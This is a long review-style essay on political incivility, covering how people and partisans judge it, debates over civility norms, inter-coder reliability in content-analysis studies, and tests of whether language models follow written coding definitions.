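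People who have never read these definitions agree fairly well about the worst acts. Stryker, Conway and Danielson (2016) asked students how uncivil they found different political behaviours. More than 80% called slurs and threats of harm "very uncivil", but fewer than 40% said the same of interruptions and attacks on someone's character. Some of this disagreement may have been about severity, since students who chose a milder answer could still have thought an interruption uncivil.

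The students rated categories, and people agree more easily about "threats of harm" than about a particular sentence. In *Political incivility is a feature, not a bug*, Gubitz (2021) showed 450 White Americans short reports of political exchanges that contained insults, threats or slurs. Slurs again stood out as the most uncivil, but respondents rated threats, such as "get punched" and "be dealt with", no more uncivil than insults such as "idiot". A rule-writer who relied on the students' answers would probably overestimate how much people agree about threats in actual comments.

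Muddiman tested whether ordinary people recognise the personal and public levels of incivility. In the first of two experiments, 258 Americans read 24 one-sentence descriptions of political behaviour, most of them adapted from news coverage, and rated each from 1 (extremely civil) to 5 (extremely uncivil). Muddiman used factor analysis to find items that people tended to rate in similar ways, and the uncivil items formed two groups that roughly matched the two levels. Average ratings were 3.88 for the personal group and 3.42 for the public group, compared with 1.68 for civil behaviour. In the second experiment, with 1,024 people, the averages were 3.64, 3.37 and 1.95.

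So many people consider both kinds of behaviour uncivil, and neither Mutz nor Papacharissi fully describes ordinary usage. The evidence for two separate levels is weaker, because in the second experiment a model that treated all the uncivil items as one group fitted the ratings almost as well as one that separated them. Participants' ratings also placed four of the 16 items that Muddiman had assigned to a level in the other group. For example, Muddiman had classed phony television advertisements that spread rumours about an opponent as public-level incivility, but the ratings grouped them with insults. People may be distinguishing hostile acts from stubborn ones, which isn't quite the distinction scholars drew between manners and democracy.

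People also differ in how readily they see incivility. Kenski, Coe and Rains (2020) studied reactions to different types of uncivil comment and linked them to readers' gender, politics and personality. Readers who scored high on the personality trait of agreeableness tended to react more strongly. These readers seem to differ in the standards they apply.

### Who said it, and to whom

Many readers judge a remark partly by the speaker's party. Muddiman gave participants identical descriptions of politicians, who belonged to the participant's own party in some cases and the opposing party in others. Participants rated their own side as less uncivil, with an average of 2.90 compared with 3.35 for the other side in the first experiment, and the pattern held in the second. Whichever party they read about, they rated personal-level incivility as worse than public-level incivility.

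Pew Research Center (2019) found a similar double standard in a survey of 10,170 American adults. Partisans demanded better conduct from the other party's officials than from their own, though few people would defend this as a principle.

Gubitz asked 450 respondents to rate six exchanges each, varying the race, gender and party of both the speaker and the target. Respondents saw more incivility when the target belonged to their own party, but the speaker's party made no detectable difference, which conflicts with Muddiman's result. They also saw more incivility when the target was a woman. There was weaker evidence that they judged women speakers more harshly than men.

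White Americans are more likely to see a statement as uncivil when it is directed at a Black American, according to the correction to *Race, Gender, and the Politics of Incivility* (Gubitz, 2022). The published article's abstract originally stated the opposite. The increase came mainly from respondents who scored low on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone favours a hierarchy among social groups. High scorers reacted about equally to Black and White targets, although the evidence for this difference between high and low scorers was fairly weak. The speaker's race had no clear effect. Every respondent was White, so the experiment can't show whether Black readers would judge the same exchanges differently.

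Unlike a party double standard, some of these differences might still seem justified after people think them over. A reader might reasonably think that an insult does more damage to a person whose group has long suffered abuse. The speaker's identity can also matter for a good reason. *Taming Uncivil Discourse*, a study prompted by the Asian American band The Slants' legal fight to trademark its name, reports that people found insulting words less insulting when they thought the speaker was trying to reclaim them. A moderator who sees the word but doesn't know who said it will miss this difference.

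### An experiment called "Incivility Does Not Exist"

In *Incivility Does Not Exist* (*Journal of Politics*, published online October 2025), Vargiu, Nai and Garzia (2026) take the argument from context furthest. They define incivility as a breach of politeness norms that people also judge socially inappropriate. They conclude that incivility exists only as a perception, because both kinds of norm vary between situations and individuals. They then ran an experiment to find out what shapes that perception.

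In February 2024, 1,884 Americans compared pairs of invented candidates for Congress. They were told a consulting company wanted to test different versions of the candidates' tweets. Each candidate had four tweets, and the last always attacked the opposing side with either an insult ("Idiots, the lot of them! #Morons") or ridicule ("Great times ahead with those superior thinkers… #Einstein"). The earlier tweets and the profile varied at random. Each respondent made three comparisons and so judged six attacks.

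They rated how impolite, unacceptable, abnormal and wrong each attack was, using a scale from 0 to 100 for each quality. The researchers averaged the last three ratings into an inappropriateness score, then averaged that with the impoliteness rating to get an incivility score. This doesn't quite match their definition, which requires an uncivil remark to be both impolite and inappropriate. A remark rated 100 for impoliteness and 0 for inappropriateness wouldn't be uncivil under the definition, but its incivility score would be 50, slightly below the average attack's 56.

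Vargiu and colleagues registered in advance their prediction that people would be more forgiving of unsurprising attacks, such as those from an aggressive candidate or in a campaign full of insults. The table gives the results.

| Change in the profile or tweets | Predicted effect on incivility rating | Observed effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Man instead of woman | Lower | +0.55 |
| Candidate who puts strength above kindness, instead of empathy above strength | Lower | +4.24 |
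| Political outsider instead of insider | Lower | +0.10 |
| Reply to an earlier attack | Lower | −0.46 |
| Moral instead of economic issue | Lower | +0.32 |
| Campaign full of insults instead of a civil one | Lower | +3.56 |
| Respondent's own party instead of undisclosed party | No prediction | −2.68 |
| Opposing party instead of undisclosed party | No prediction | +3.93 |

None of the predictions held. Four of the six features made no detectable difference. The candidate's aggressiveness and the tone of the campaign each had the opposite effect from the one predicted. Party had the effect that earlier research would suggest.

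Vargiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversals. Respondents may have judged the candidate, the campaign and the tweet together, so that an aggressive candidate made all of it seem more aggressive. Or the experiment may have primed them. The second explanation is plausible because, according to the paper's supplement, the tweets about hostile campaigns began "Loser! Jerk! Dummy!" and ended with the hashtag "#UncivilClimate", so respondents had seen the word "uncivil" shortly before they rated the attack.

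### Do the results support the title?

If incivility is whatever people judge to break certain norms, then it depends on people's judgments by definition, and no result of this experiment could have refuted the title. Something that depends on people's judgments can still be stable. Money is only money because people treat it as such, and shopkeepers hardly ever disagree about whether a banknote counts. For someone writing rules, how much judgments of incivility vary, and with what, matters more than the fact that incivility depends on them.

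The effects of context were small here. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 23 points, so even the largest effect, 4.24 points, was less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Vargiu and colleagues also fitted a model with all the varied features and each respondent's gender, political interest, partisanship and view of the issue's importance, and it explained about 4% of the variation in ratings. Four of the six predicted influences had no detectable effect, which is also roughly what one would expect if people were mainly reacting to the words.

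A preliminary test with 1,845 other Americans suggests that the words mattered much more than the context. On a scale from 1 (very respectful) to 9 (very disrespectful), the three insults later used in the experiment averaged about 7.8 and the three examples of ridicule about 5.8. That gap is a quarter of the scale and roughly one standard deviation, while the largest context effect was about 4% of its scale. The comparison is rough because the two tests asked slightly different questions, but question wording alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

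The ratings also reflected more than dislike of the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated attacks by the other party 6.6 points more uncivil than attacks by their own. The gap was 17.1 points when they rated how warmly they felt towards the candidates, also from 0 to 100. Many people evidently could dislike a candidate without condemning the candidate's language to the same degree.

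However, 6.6 points can matter a lot when ratings become decisions. Suppose a site counts any rating above 60 as a vote to remove an attack, and ratings follow a bell curve with the average and spread found in this experiment. About 38% of readers would vote to remove an attack by their own party, compared with 49% for the same words from the other party, so p, in the notation used earlier, changes by 11 percentage points. A community dominated by one party could easily remove its opponents' borderline posts and keep its own.

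Most of the variation is still unexplained. Some comes from the difference between insults and ridicule. The rest is a mixture of strict and lenient standards, different ways of using a 100-point scale, and carelessness, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate these. People saw less incivility if they had stronger authoritarian or populist attitudes, were more narcissistic, or felt more marginalised, but these correlations were small too. The strongest was with support for aggression on behalf of authority, where each extra point on a seven-point scale went with an incivility rating 1.86 points lower. Ratings probably do depend on who is judging, but these traits explain little about how.

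The paper's title is less well supported than the claim that incivility depends mostly on the words and the reader, and a little on the situation. But the experiment covers only a narrow range of remarks. All six attacks were obvious mockery or abuse of political opponents, and none was as mild as "You're really missing the point here, Neil". Context might matter more for remarks like that, because their wording is less clearly uncivil.

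### Whom do civility rules protect?

Critics of civility norms argue that powerful people use them to silence protest. Gubitz calls one version of this "civility policing", in which politicians and commentators label a protest uncivil to discredit it. Gubitz analyzed cable news coverage from January 2009 to January 2021 and found that speakers were much more likely to call a protest uncivil if it came from the other party, even after accounting for what the protesters did. Gubitz also found some evidence that speakers on Fox News applied the label more often to protests about race or gender.

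Gubitz suspects that many of these complaints are made in bad faith. The coverage shows a double standard but not the motive for it, because sincere bias would produce much the same pattern on television as a deliberate strategy. Muddiman's participants also judged the other party more harshly, even though they were answering a survey anonymously and had no protest to discredit.

Defenders of slavery dismissed abolitionist arguments as uncivil because they found them offensive, according to a philosopher writing on the Blog of the APA, the American Philosophical Association's site. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison did use fierce invective. Even a perfectly consistent rule about tone would have removed much of what he wrote and kept a courteous defence of slavery. Jamieson and colleagues quote the sociologist Michael Schudson's view that democracy "may require withdrawal from civility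 itself", and describe invective as a way for marginalised people to assert their identity and power.

Another of Gubitz's experiments, with 2,700 Black and White Americans, gives this argument some support. Black respondents who were reminded of their community's history of disruptive protest said they were more willing to take part in politics, including by blocking traffic. They were also less likely to see many of the protest activities as uncivil. The experiment did not track whether they later took part.

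Defenders of civility reply that rude speech often hurts people with little power. Jamieson and colleagues mention women who objected online to sexist portrayals of Hillary Clinton in 2008 and were attacked for it. They also cite experiments in which people who were treated rudely thought less effectively and were less creative. If abuse drives some people out of a discussion, they will contribute less to a forum without civility rules, even if everyone is free to speak. Critics can answer that a rule against harassment would deal with this without policing tone. But moderators would then have to judge what counts as harassment, and some of the same borderline cases would come back.

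After a gunman shot Representative Gabrielle Giffords and killed six people in January 2011, many Americans called for more civil political debate, and others immediately objected. Massaro and Stryker, in *Freedom of Speech, Liberal Democracy, and Emerging Evidence on Civility*, considered constitutional, political and practical objections and found none compelling enough to abandon the effort. They thought it more important to ask whether and how incivility does harm. On that approach, a forum would need evidence that a kind of remark damages discussion before banning it, and some members' distaste for the remark would not be enough.

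William Keith and Robert Danisch defend civility by distinguishing two kinds in *Beyond Civility*, a book discussed by the philosopher on the Blog of the APA. "Weak civility" is roughly politeness. "Strong civility" means engaging with differences in ways that can lead to peaceful change, and it can include confrontation, protest and civil disobedience. They call it "pseudocivility" when someone uses the norms of politeness as an excuse not to engage with a serious disagreement.

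Keith and Danisch give the example of Stephanie Wilkinson, the owner of the Red Hen restaurant, who in 2018 asked the White House press secretary, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, to leave because Sanders defended the Trump administration. Wilkinson spoke to Sanders privately, explained why and offered the food for free. Commentators on both sides assumed this was uncivil and argued about whether it was justified. Keith and Danisch suggest that it was civil, in the strong sense.

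The philosopher objects that the public will never adopt a distinction under which one act can be both civil and uncivil. That is probably true of public argument, but it matters less for a codebook, since a project can teach its coders two labels in an afternoon. Coders may still disagree about which protests are strongly civil, because that depends on whether a protest will "deepen a sense of community" and help bring about peaceful change, and its supporters and opponents are likely to predict different results. Coders would agree much more easily on whether Wilkinson was polite.

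The philosopher also complains that civility works as a double standard, because people demand it of their opponents but reject accusations of incivility against their own side. Defenders can reasonably reply that the fault is in how people apply the norm, and that they should apply it evenly. Swapping the parties in a comment and checking whether the decision changes would catch moderators who favour their own side. But it wouldn't answer people who think Garrison had good reason to be rude, because they object to the rule itself, and a moderator who enforced it impartially would still remove Garrison's posts.

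## How reliably have researchers coded incivility?

Small teams that train together can code incivility fairly consistently, though their agreement tends to fall just short of the conventional threshold of 0.80. People who get written rules but little practice agree much less, with most scores between 0.2 and 0.4.

Many studies build on Coe, Kenski and Rains's research on newspaper comments, which divided incivility into name-calling, aspersions on ideas or behaviour, accusations of lying, vulgarity, and pejorative remarks about how someone speaks. Training their coders took six weeks. *Better Crowdcoding* (Budak, Garrett and Sude, 2021) kept the core of this definition, added attempts to silence others, and used a single verdict for each post. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) gave memes separate labels for incivility and intolerance, following Rossini's distinction. *Measuring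 the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) covered hate speech, a different concept that is about as hard to define.

| Study | Definition | Coders | Preparation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budak and colleagues | Unnecessarily disrespectful, or trying to silence others | Four undergraduates | Codebook, training and discussion | alpha 0.77 |
| Budak and colleagues | Same | 217 students | None, or a few minutes | alpha 0.21 to 0.25 |
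| Budak and colleagues | Same | 677 crowd workers | None, or a few minutes | alpha 0.36 to 0.38 |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Incivility: rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone | Two experts | Guidelines and two group sessions | kappa 0.77 |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Same | Each expert with a trained non-expert | Same | kappa 0.38 to 0.39 |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Intolerance: content that threatens democracy and pluralism | Two experts | Same | kappa 0.78 |
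| Herrmann and colleagues | Same | Each expert with a trained non-expert | Same | kappa 0.37 to 0.42 |
| Ross and colleagues | Hate speech, by published definitions | Six researchers, two per tweet | Knew the definitions | alpha 0.38 |
| Ross and colleagues | Hate speech, by Twitter's definition or none | 56 internet users | None | alpha 0.18 to 0.29 |

Small differences between these scores mean little. Cohen's kappa usually comes out close to alpha, but the studies coded different material, and alpha depends on how common incivility is. *Incivility as a Violation of Communication Norms in Public Online Discussions* (Bormann, 2022) cites content analyses that found 22% to 53% of comments uncivil. If two coders agreed on 90% of comments, that difference in prevalence could move alpha from about 0.71 to 0.80. Prevalence can't explain the much larger gap between Budak and colleagues' trained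 team and everyone else, because half the posts the researchers gave to students and crowd workers were uncivil, which should have favoured a high alpha.

### Do narrower labels help?

One might expect coders to agree more about a concrete feature, such as swearing, than about incivility as a whole. Budak and colleagues distinguish manifest content, which a coder can point to, such as a swear word, from latent content, which a coder has to infer, such as whether a remark is unnecessarily disrespectful. Some sub-types of incivility, including aspersions, are also latent.

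Sub-types also give coders more ways to disagree. Suppose two coders read 100 comments and agree that 90 are civil and ten uncivil. They agree that four of the ten are name-calling and two are aspersions, but one coder labels the other four name-calling and the other labels them aspersions. Alpha is 1 for incivility overall, about 0.65 for name-calling and about 0.48 for aspersions. But if vulgarity is easy to spot and aspersions aren't, an overall label that combines them will be less reliable than the label for vulgarity alone.

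Something like the first case happened with the memes. Herrmann and colleagues asked annotators who saw incivility in a meme to say whether it was vulgarity, an attack or an aspersion. At least two of their three annotators called about 890 of the 2,030 memes uncivil, but the counts for the three types add up to only 688. So for at least 200 memes, a majority saw incivility but no majority agreed on its type. Vulgarity accounted for 537 of the 688, perhaps because it was the easiest type to recognise or the most common.

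This matters to a site that treats the types differently. If its rule allows swearing but forbids personal attacks, two moderators who both call a comment uncivil may still disagree about whether to remove it. If the site acts only on whether a comment is uncivil, their disagreement about the type is harmless.

The overall scores also don't show that coding by sub-type improves reliability. Budak and colleagues' team judged incivility directly and reached 0.77, the same score as Herrmann and colleagues' experts, who had to name a sub-type. But one team coded posts and the other coded memes, which are too different for this comparison to settle whether sub-types help.

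### Codebooks, practice and crowds

Budak and colleagues tested what kind of instruction helps ordinary people code incivility. Four undergraduates, led by one of the researchers, first trained on a codebook. They independently labelled posts from social media and news sites, then argued over their disagreements until they reached consensus. The researchers picked 15 of the civil posts and 15 of the uncivil ones, including some the team had struggled to agree on. They gave all 30 to students at Ohio State University and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

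Every participant saw a one-sentence description of each label. The team randomly assigned participants to also get the codebook, a practice exercise, both or neither. The codebook was the team's own 572-word document, and a short summary of it appeared above each post. In the exercise, participants labelled seven posts and learned after each one whether they had matched the team's answer and why that answer was right.

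Neither the codebook nor practice, alone or together, made participants agree much more with each other. Among students, alpha was 0.25 without instruction, 0.21 with the codebook, 0.25 with practice and 0.24 with both. Among crowd workers, it was 0.36 without instruction and 0.38 in each of the other three groups.

Accuracy, measured as agreement with the trained team's verdicts, rose among crowd workers from 67% without instruction to 73% with both the codebook and practice. Guessing would have given 50%. Students showed no reliable improvement overall.

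It may seem odd that crowd workers came to agree more with the team without agreeing more with each other. But in the formula given earlier, alpha depends on how much p, the share of people who call a post uncivil, varies from post to post. Let a be the average p for posts the team called uncivil, and b the average for posts it called civil. With 15 posts of each kind,

accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2,

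so a − b was 0.34 without instruction and 0.46 with both kinds. The part of the variance in p that follows the team's verdicts is ((a − b)/2)², or about 0.029 and 0.053. If workers used the two labels about equally often, the total variance was a quarter of alpha, or about 0.090 and 0.095. The team's verdicts therefore account for about a third of the variation without instruction and more than half of it with instruction. Workers agreed with each other about as much as before, but their shared view had moved closer to the team's.

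Instruction also made both groups more likely to call any post uncivil, so they matched the team more often on uncivil posts and less often on civil ones. Among students, practice raised the odds of a correct answer by 33% on uncivil posts and cut them by 37% on civil ones. Five of the seven practice posts were uncivil, which may have led people to expect more incivility. That can't be the whole explanation, because crowd workers who got only the codebook shifted in the same direction.

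On a real site, this trade-off could mean that instruction lowers overall accuracy. Suppose instruction raises accuracy from 55% to 72% on uncivil posts and lowers it from 79% to 74% on civil ones. These figures are invented, but their averages, 67% before instruction and 73% after, match those in the experiment. If only one post in ten were uncivil, overall accuracy would fall from about 77% to 74%, and moderators would wrongly flag more civil posts.

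Budak and colleagues then used the participants' answers to simulate crowds of different sizes. They drew between one and 31 people for each post, took the majority vote and repeated the process 1,000 times. The majority vote of three crowd workers who had done the practice exercise was 77% accurate. Crowd workers with only the codebook, or with no instruction, did not reach 75% at any group size.

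The researchers also calculated the cost of each method at $15 an hour. Three workers per post needed about two and a half hours in total with practice alone, and about four hours with practice and the codebook, for similar accuracy. Giving workers no instruction was the best value if a researcher would pay only $1 for each percentage point of accuracy. Practice alone was the best value in the vast majority of cases, and the codebook never was, with or without practice.

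When uninstructed crowd workers labelled posts by majority vote, their accuracy peaked at five workers per post and with 31 fell back to about the level of a single worker, 68%. A majority vote among 31 workers should cancel most random errors, so most of these workers must have disagreed with the team's view on roughly a third of the posts. Budak and colleagues suspect that regular Mechanical Turk workers have developed shared labelling habits. Among students, accuracy rose with group size regardless of the instruction they had received.

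### A definition without a codebook

Ross and colleagues tested a definition much shorter than a codebook, Twitter's rule against "hateful conduct". The rule prohibited promoting violence against people, or attacking or threatening them, because of their race, religion or other listed characteristics. The researchers showed 56 people 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis and asked whether each was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was. They randomly assigned participants to see either the rule above every tweet or no definition.

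People who saw the rule did not consistently agree with one another more than people who did not. But the rule did lead them to favor banning more of the tweets, 33% compared with 18% in the other group. They gave the same answer about hate speech and about banning in all but 18 of 500 cases. This may be because the rule was about what Twitter bans, so anyone who decided that a tweet met the definition had little reason to keep it. They called 33% of the tweets hate speech, compared with 40% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

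The rule also had little effect on which tweets people picked out. For each tweet, Ross and colleagues calculated the share of each group that called it hate speech, and the two groups' shares had a correlation of 0.895. Averages over 25 or more people are much steadier than one person's answers, so with an alpha of about 0.25, which is typical of this study, one would expect a correlation of about 0.90 between groups of this size even if the rule made no difference.

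So a group of about 30 people can give a fairly stable estimate of p for each tweet even when any two of them often disagree. Ross and colleagues suggest collecting more opinions on each message and predicting how hateful it is, instead of a yes or no, though a moderator would still need a cut-off.

The experiment was small, and it doesn't show that all definitions are useless. Twitter's definition left a lot open to interpretation. One of Ross and colleagues' examples is "the refugees will live off our money", which generalises about refugees but may or may not attack them. Before the experiment, six of the researchers had labelled several hundred tweets, with two of them labelling each tweet. Although they knew the published definitions of hate speech, their alpha was only 0.38. They had collected the tweets by searching for hashtags that people often use as insults, such as #Rapefugees,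 so the sample probably contained few clearly harmless tweets, which tends to lower alpha.

### Is the agreement in the text or in the team?

Crowd workers who read the same codebook as Budak and colleagues' team reached half the team's alpha. Perhaps the codebook left out part of what the team agreed on. Coders who meet regularly hear how their colleagues treat sarcasm or a borderline insult and may start to do the same without anyone writing it down. Krippendorff requires coders to work from identical written instructions "and only these", so that other qualified people could replace them. If a team relies on unwritten habits, new coders will get different results from the same text.

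In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper about auditing codebooks for use with language models, Tai and Li suggest that this happened with a codebook on another subject. The political scientist Tom Hunter wrote the codebook to classify European leaders' statements about EU summits as claiming credit, sharing it, shifting blame or simply describing what happened. Hunter reported an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision. According to Tai and Li, independent coders who used only the released codebook reached about 0.43.

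The 0.43 probably doesn't measure human coders' reliability, though. Tai and Li take it from a study by Eddie Yang and others, and they say in their appendix that the study's benchmark compares a language model's labels with the original ones. Yang (2025) likewise presents the study as a test of how well language models reproduce existing labels. A low score might therefore reflect a weak model, an incomplete codebook or mistakes in the original labels. The leaders also spoke several languages, so some of the gap could come from translation if Hunter's coders read the original speeches and the model read English translations.

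Tai and Li offer better evidence from the codebook itself. One passage treats statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as only description, but another lets coders assign credit for future actions. Hunter's coders presumably settled on a way to handle such statements, but a newcomer couldn't have learned it from the codebook.

In Budak and colleagues' comparison, both groups at least used the same codebook, but the result could have other explanations. The team's 0.77 may not come from the 30 test posts, which the researchers had chosen to be challenging, and the team might have scored well below 0.77 on those. Crowd workers earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and some may have skimmed the codebook. They also lacked the team's long practice, which might have taught the undergraduates to apply the written rules properly rather than to follow unwritten rules of their own.

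Some of the gap may be due to differences in knowledge. The trained coders often disagreed because some knew more about politics and so recognised misinformation, or because not all of them knew a piece of derogatory slang. An outsider who doesn't know that a word is a slur will make mistakes under any codebook, and a glossary might help more than a new rule.

Herrmann and colleagues' study avoids some of these problems. Its two experts and trained non-expert had the same guidelines, attended the same sessions and labelled the same memes, so difficult memes can't explain why the experts agreed more with each other than with the non-expert. The experts agreed on 88% of incivility labels and 90% of intolerance labels, while the non-expert agreed with them on 67% to 71% of labels. Separating incivility from intolerance did not close the gap, which was about equally wide for both.

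With only one non-expert, carelessness could explain the disagreement with the experts, but for intolerance the non-expert seems to have applied a broader standard, or misunderstood the experts' narrower one. The non-expert and one of the experts agreed on 67% of memes, with a kappa of 0.37. If the researchers calculated both figures from yes-or-no labels, as they appear to have done, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 48% of memes. With two labels, chance agreement falls below 50% only if one person labels more than half the memes intolerant and the other labels fewer than half. The final labels put 37% of memes in that category, and the experts rarely disagreed, so the non-expert must have been the one above half. Careless errors that were equally likely in both directions could have moved the non-expert's share from 37% towards half but not past it. The figures for incivility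 show no clear direction.

This still doesn't prove that the experts relied on habits they had developed together. They also knew the research literature, and other experts who had never met them might have judged incivility the same way.

A better test would train two teams separately on one codebook and then have both label the same new posts. If agreement were 0.77 within each team but only 0.50 between teams, much of the agreement within teams would come from conventions that each had developed for itself. If agreement between teams were also 0.77, training would have taught both teams to read the text the same way, and the site could expect the same of new moderators trained like them. None of these studies ran that test. The result would also matter to users, who can read a site's rules but don't see the conventions its moderators work out in meetings.

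### How discussion and retesting raise the figures

Researchers usually publish the alpha they reached at the end of training, but some of the improvement on earlier rounds may be luck. The coders in the earlier example of a quiet forum split on 10% of posts and have an alpha of 0.61. In a fresh sample of 100 posts, they have about a 32% chance of splitting on eight or fewer, which would lift alpha above 0.667 if they still used "uncivil" about as often. If they can test themselves up to three times, stopping once they pass, they have about a 69% chance of reporting an adequate alpha without improving.

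Training probably does improve agreement between coders, but readers can't tell by how much if they see only the final score. A team could report the scores from every round, then run one final test on new posts and publish the result whatever it is. Researchers can also make a codebook look more reliable by dropping categories that never pass the reliability test. Tai and Li cite earlier work showing that people who build datasets often under-report how they developed their guidelines and managed quality.

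Rechecking only the disputed items raises agreement as well. After a first round, Herrmann and colleagues held a session to align their annotators' interpretations, then had them relabel the memes on which the two experts had disagreed. They don't state in the main text whether the published kappas come from before or after this step. Suppose two experts agree on 80% of memes at first and settle half of their disputes in a second round. With 44% of memes uncivil, kappa would rise from about 0.59 to 0.80. Some of that increase might reflect a better understanding of the guidelines. But the experts wouldn't recheck the memes on which they had agreed by luck or for different reasons, so the second round could only raise kappa.

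The final labels came from a majority vote of the three annotators. Whenever the two experts agreed, the non-expert's vote made no difference, so the labels mostly reflect the experts' standard.

Discussion can also shift the labels in one direction. In Budak and colleagues' team, posts that had divided the coders were somewhat more likely to end up labeled uncivil after discussion. This may often have been right, since one coder might have noticed a brief insult in a long post that the others had missed. But the team then scored everyone else against its consensus, so a crowd worker who called a post civil was marked wrong if the team had settled on uncivil, even if some of the trained coders had first called it civil too.

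## Do language models apply the definition they are given?

A coding team can meet to decide how to handle sarcasm, but a language model has only the written instructions and what it learned about words like "uncivil" during training.

### Scoring politicians' tweets

Törnberg and Chueri (2026), in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to score about 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries. They define incivility as hostile, disrespectful or contemptuous political language. They estimate that the share of severely uncivil tweets roughly doubled, from 2.7% in 2017 to 5.8% in 2021–22.

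The model scored each tweet from 0 to 3. Criticism without insults or contempt gets 0. Sarcasm, mockery and swearing for emphasis get 1. Direct attacks get 2, including accusations of lying, corruption or incompetence, so "The minister is incompetent" scores 2 while "The policy failed" scores 0. Threats, dehumanising language and calls to exclude a group from society or politics get 3. "Fix the damn road" would score 1, "You're an idiot, Neil" would score 2, and the polite proposal to take the vote away from people of Neil's faith would probably score 3. The rubric therefore puts what Rossini calls intolerance at the top of the same scale as rudeness.

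The rubric also covers several cases that tend to divide coders. If a politician quotes abuse to condemn it, or reports a threat without endorsing it, the model should score the politician's own attitude, which usually means 0. Unclear tweets get 0, and if the choice between two scores is unclear, the model should give the lower one. For example, "You're really missing the point here, Neil" is slightly condescending and might score 1, but it should get 0 if there is doubt. The model received only the text of each tweet, without the politician's name or party, which made it harder to favour one side. It also didn't receive the message the politician was replying to.

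Four trained coders scored 1,195 of the tweets without seeing the model's answers. Törnberg and Chueri measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large gaps between scores more than small ones. Agreement between the model and the coders was 0.74, or 0.80 after an adjustment for the sample's unusually high share of borderline tweets. Agreement between the two main coders was 0.77 on 197 tweets. Törnberg and Chueri give no adjusted figure for the coders, so 0.74 is probably the fairer figure to compare with 0.77. The model and the coders agreed least on Greek tweets, at 0.63 after adjustment, but that figure comes from only 46 tweets.

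The model missed more severe incivility than it wrongly flagged. Coders agreed with 84% of its "severe" verdicts (its precision), but it found only 65% of the tweets that coders considered severe (its recall). If those rates hold for all the tweets, coders would have rated about 7.5% of the later tweets severe (5.8% × 0.84/0.65), compared with the model's 5.8%. The instruction to choose the lower score may explain part of this gap. The estimated doubling would still hold if the model's error rates stayed about the same over the years.

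### When the usual meaning is enough

A model could get scores like these without relying much on the rubric. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, distinguish a background concept, everything people associate with a word, from the specific version that researchers write into a codebook. Models have learned what "protest" usually means, but researchers often mean something narrower or broader. One American project counts rallies in support of a cause as protests, while another codebook excludes them. The codebook for a dataset on political violence in Pakistan doesn't count a mob beating up police officers as a "riot", because it reserves that label for clashes that don't involve the state.

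Suppose the ordinary meaning of "uncivil" and a site's written rule give the same answer for 90% of comments. A model that ignores the rule and applies the ordinary meaning perfectly will be 90% accurate. But it will be wrong about all of the other 10%, which are the comments the owners wrote the rule to treat differently, perhaps because they wanted to allow swearing. Accuracy on those comments is therefore a much better test than overall accuracy of whether the model applies the rule. In the tweet study, it would be useful to check whether the model gives a 2 to accusations of incompetence, which many readers would consider ordinary criticism.

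Halterman and Keith propose behavioural tests, in which researchers change the input in a controlled way and see whether the answers change as they should. Many of these tests need no human labels, so a team can run them before it pays any coders. Halterman and Keith tested four fairly small open models on three political science codebooks and found that the models had trouble following the instructions. Training the models on human-coded examples improved performance by up to 55%, but a model trained this way may learn the coding team's unwritten habits as well as its written rules.

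*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this kind on news reports. Four small models had to classify what one political actor did to another into one of 15 categories. The distinctions can be fine. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it as yielding.

They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall:

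F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Averaged over the categories, F1 was 0.457 when the models had only the category names, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with added examples and rules for difficult cases, so the models used the written guidance. When they only had to distinguish cooperation from conflict, the names alone gave 0.893 and the full guidance 0.914, so the usual meanings of the words were almost sufficient for this easier task.

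The researchers then altered the codebook and ran the models again on 312 of the texts.

| Change to the codebook | What should happen | Short definitions | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the entries | No answers change | 25.5% changed | 21.2% changed |
| Replace category names with neutral codes | Performance stays the same | F1 of 0.566 | F1 of 0.519 |
| Attach each name to a different definition | Answers follow the definitions | F1 of 0.105 | F1 of 0.081 |

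With the full guidance, reversing the order of the entries changed a fifth of the answers, but accuracy only went from 62% to about 63%. If a site's moderation model behaved this way, reordering the rules could change whose comments it removed without changing its accuracy.

The models did fairly well with neutral codes, which shows that they could work from definitions without familiar names. They did very badly when the names and definitions conflicted. He and colleagues warn against concluding that names override definitions, because their altered prompts still used some of the original names in the instructions and definitions, which gave the models contradictory guidance. People might have struggled with these prompts too, but the study didn't test any. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

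Tai and Li repeated the neutral-code test with Llama 3.3, a larger model with 70 billion parameters. Average F1 fell only from 0.72 to 0.69 on the codebook for violence in Pakistan and rose slightly on the credit-claiming codebook, though F1 for the category "Other" dropped from 0.40 to 0.24. These averages are encouraging, but a model that can use a definition when the label is a neutral code might still fail to use it when the label is a familiar word.

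Models also risk following a definition too readily. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, found that a model's existing understanding of a concept limits how far written instructions can steer it, but that models will still confidently apply an incorrect definition. A site's owners therefore can't rely on a model's confidence to tell whether a rule is bad.

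### Correct answers for the wrong reasons

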